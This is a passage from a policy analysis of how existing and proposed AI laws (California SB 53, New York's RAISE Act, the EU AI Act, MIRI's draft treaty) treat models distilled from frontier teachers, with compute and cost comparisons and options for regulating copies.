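Anthropic and OpenAI also support tighter export controls on chips. Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for these controls because distillation at scale requires advanced chips. This is only partly true, because the teacher's owner supplies the chips that generate the text, and tuning the 30-billion-parameter student on as many as 100 billion tokens would cost about $25,000. Export controls can do more to limit pretraining a strong base model, running experiments and doing large amounts of reinforcement learning. They would do little against someone who starts from a free base model and wants one narrow skill.

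### What rules on training compute cover

Legislators often use training compute to decide which models to regulate because developers can calculate it before training a model. But a copy can take far less compute to train than its teacher. In the worked example, the teacher took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the student took 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (about $3.8 million) including a new base model, or 2.2 × 10²² FLOP (about $30,000) starting from a free one.

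| Rule | Main threshold | Student with a new base model | Student built on a free base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, distillation clause passed in 2025 | $5 million for the student | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Covered by basic duties | Normally no new duties for the person tuning it |
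| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 10²³ for post-training | Prohibited | Probably allowed |

**California.** SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes the original training of any model the developer modified and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the training of a separate teacher. The student falls short of the threshold by a factor of 37. The teacher is covered, and if its developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the developer must explain how it protects unreleased parameters from theft. The law has no matching requirement for protecting outputs from distillers. The legislature recognized that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and that further laws may then be necessary.

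**New York.** The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the student's own compute cost was above $5 million. The teacher in the example would qualify, but the student would fall below the cost limit. If the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed instead of 50%, pretraining the same student would cost about $5.4 million, and the student would count as a frontier model.

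Even then, the student's developer might have had no duties. The 2025 version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, which excludes a company that only makes cheap copies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue threshold for the largest developers. The student is also far below California's compute threshold, so the change doesn't bring it within the law.

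**European Union.** The student with a new base model took 27 times as much compute as the Commission's guideline threshold for a general-purpose model. Its developer would have to provide technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions if the model is open-source. But the AI Act presumes systemic risk only above 3.7 times the student's compute, and a developer must routinely assess and reduce the risk of serious harm only above that level.

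Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data rarely changes this result. Even if the teacher writes 100 billion tokens to produce the 10 billion used for tuning, that adds only 2 × 10²³ FLOP. With 1.2 trillion teacher tokens, roughly the estimated size of Alibaba's campaign, the total would still be only about 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To reach 10²⁵, the teacher would have to generate about 3.6 trillion tokens. The calculation also requires the teacher's active parameter count, which the owner of a closed model usually keeps secret.

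Someone who tunes another developer's model becomes a provider under the guidelines only if the tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, and here it uses 0.8%. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities. It could use that power on a dangerous student model, but it would first have to learn that the model exists and what it can do.

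In November 2025, MIRI proposed a draft treaty under which countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. It is much stricter than the laws because it is meant to stop the development of more powerful AI. The student model with a new base model would be illegal. A smaller student model, the size of Llama 3 8B and trained on as much text, would stay within the training limit.

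The draft treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A cluster of exactly 16 would be exempt, and it could tune the student on already collected text in less than three days. The treaty would therefore do more to stop people from building new teachers than from training students on existing ones.

### Regulating copies without a compute threshold

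A legislature could count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. The example student's total would then be about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table, but so would the total for a harmless model that a company distilled from the same teacher to sort its email. Developers would also need a rule for accidental distillation from chatbot text on the web. New York's cost limit was one way to exclude minor cases, but a limit low enough to cover a student model that cost $30,000 would also cover many university projects.

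Regulators could instead test what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Capabilities are a better measure of danger than compute, and this approach would treat distilled and ordinary models alike. But it is hard to decide who must run the tests, because people upload thousands of modified models, and a careful evaluation of hacking or biological skills could easily cost more than $30,000. A regulator might require tests only from companies that publish strong base models or offer models to many users, but that would miss someone who tunes a model in private.

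Rules for teacher models are easier to enforce because few companies can build them. A government could require the owners of the most capable closed models to verify large customers, protect reasoning traces and report suspected copying campaigns, so that a company with strong defenses would not lose business to one without them. For open-weight models, the developer or a regulator would have to judge before release what a cheaply trained student model could learn from them.
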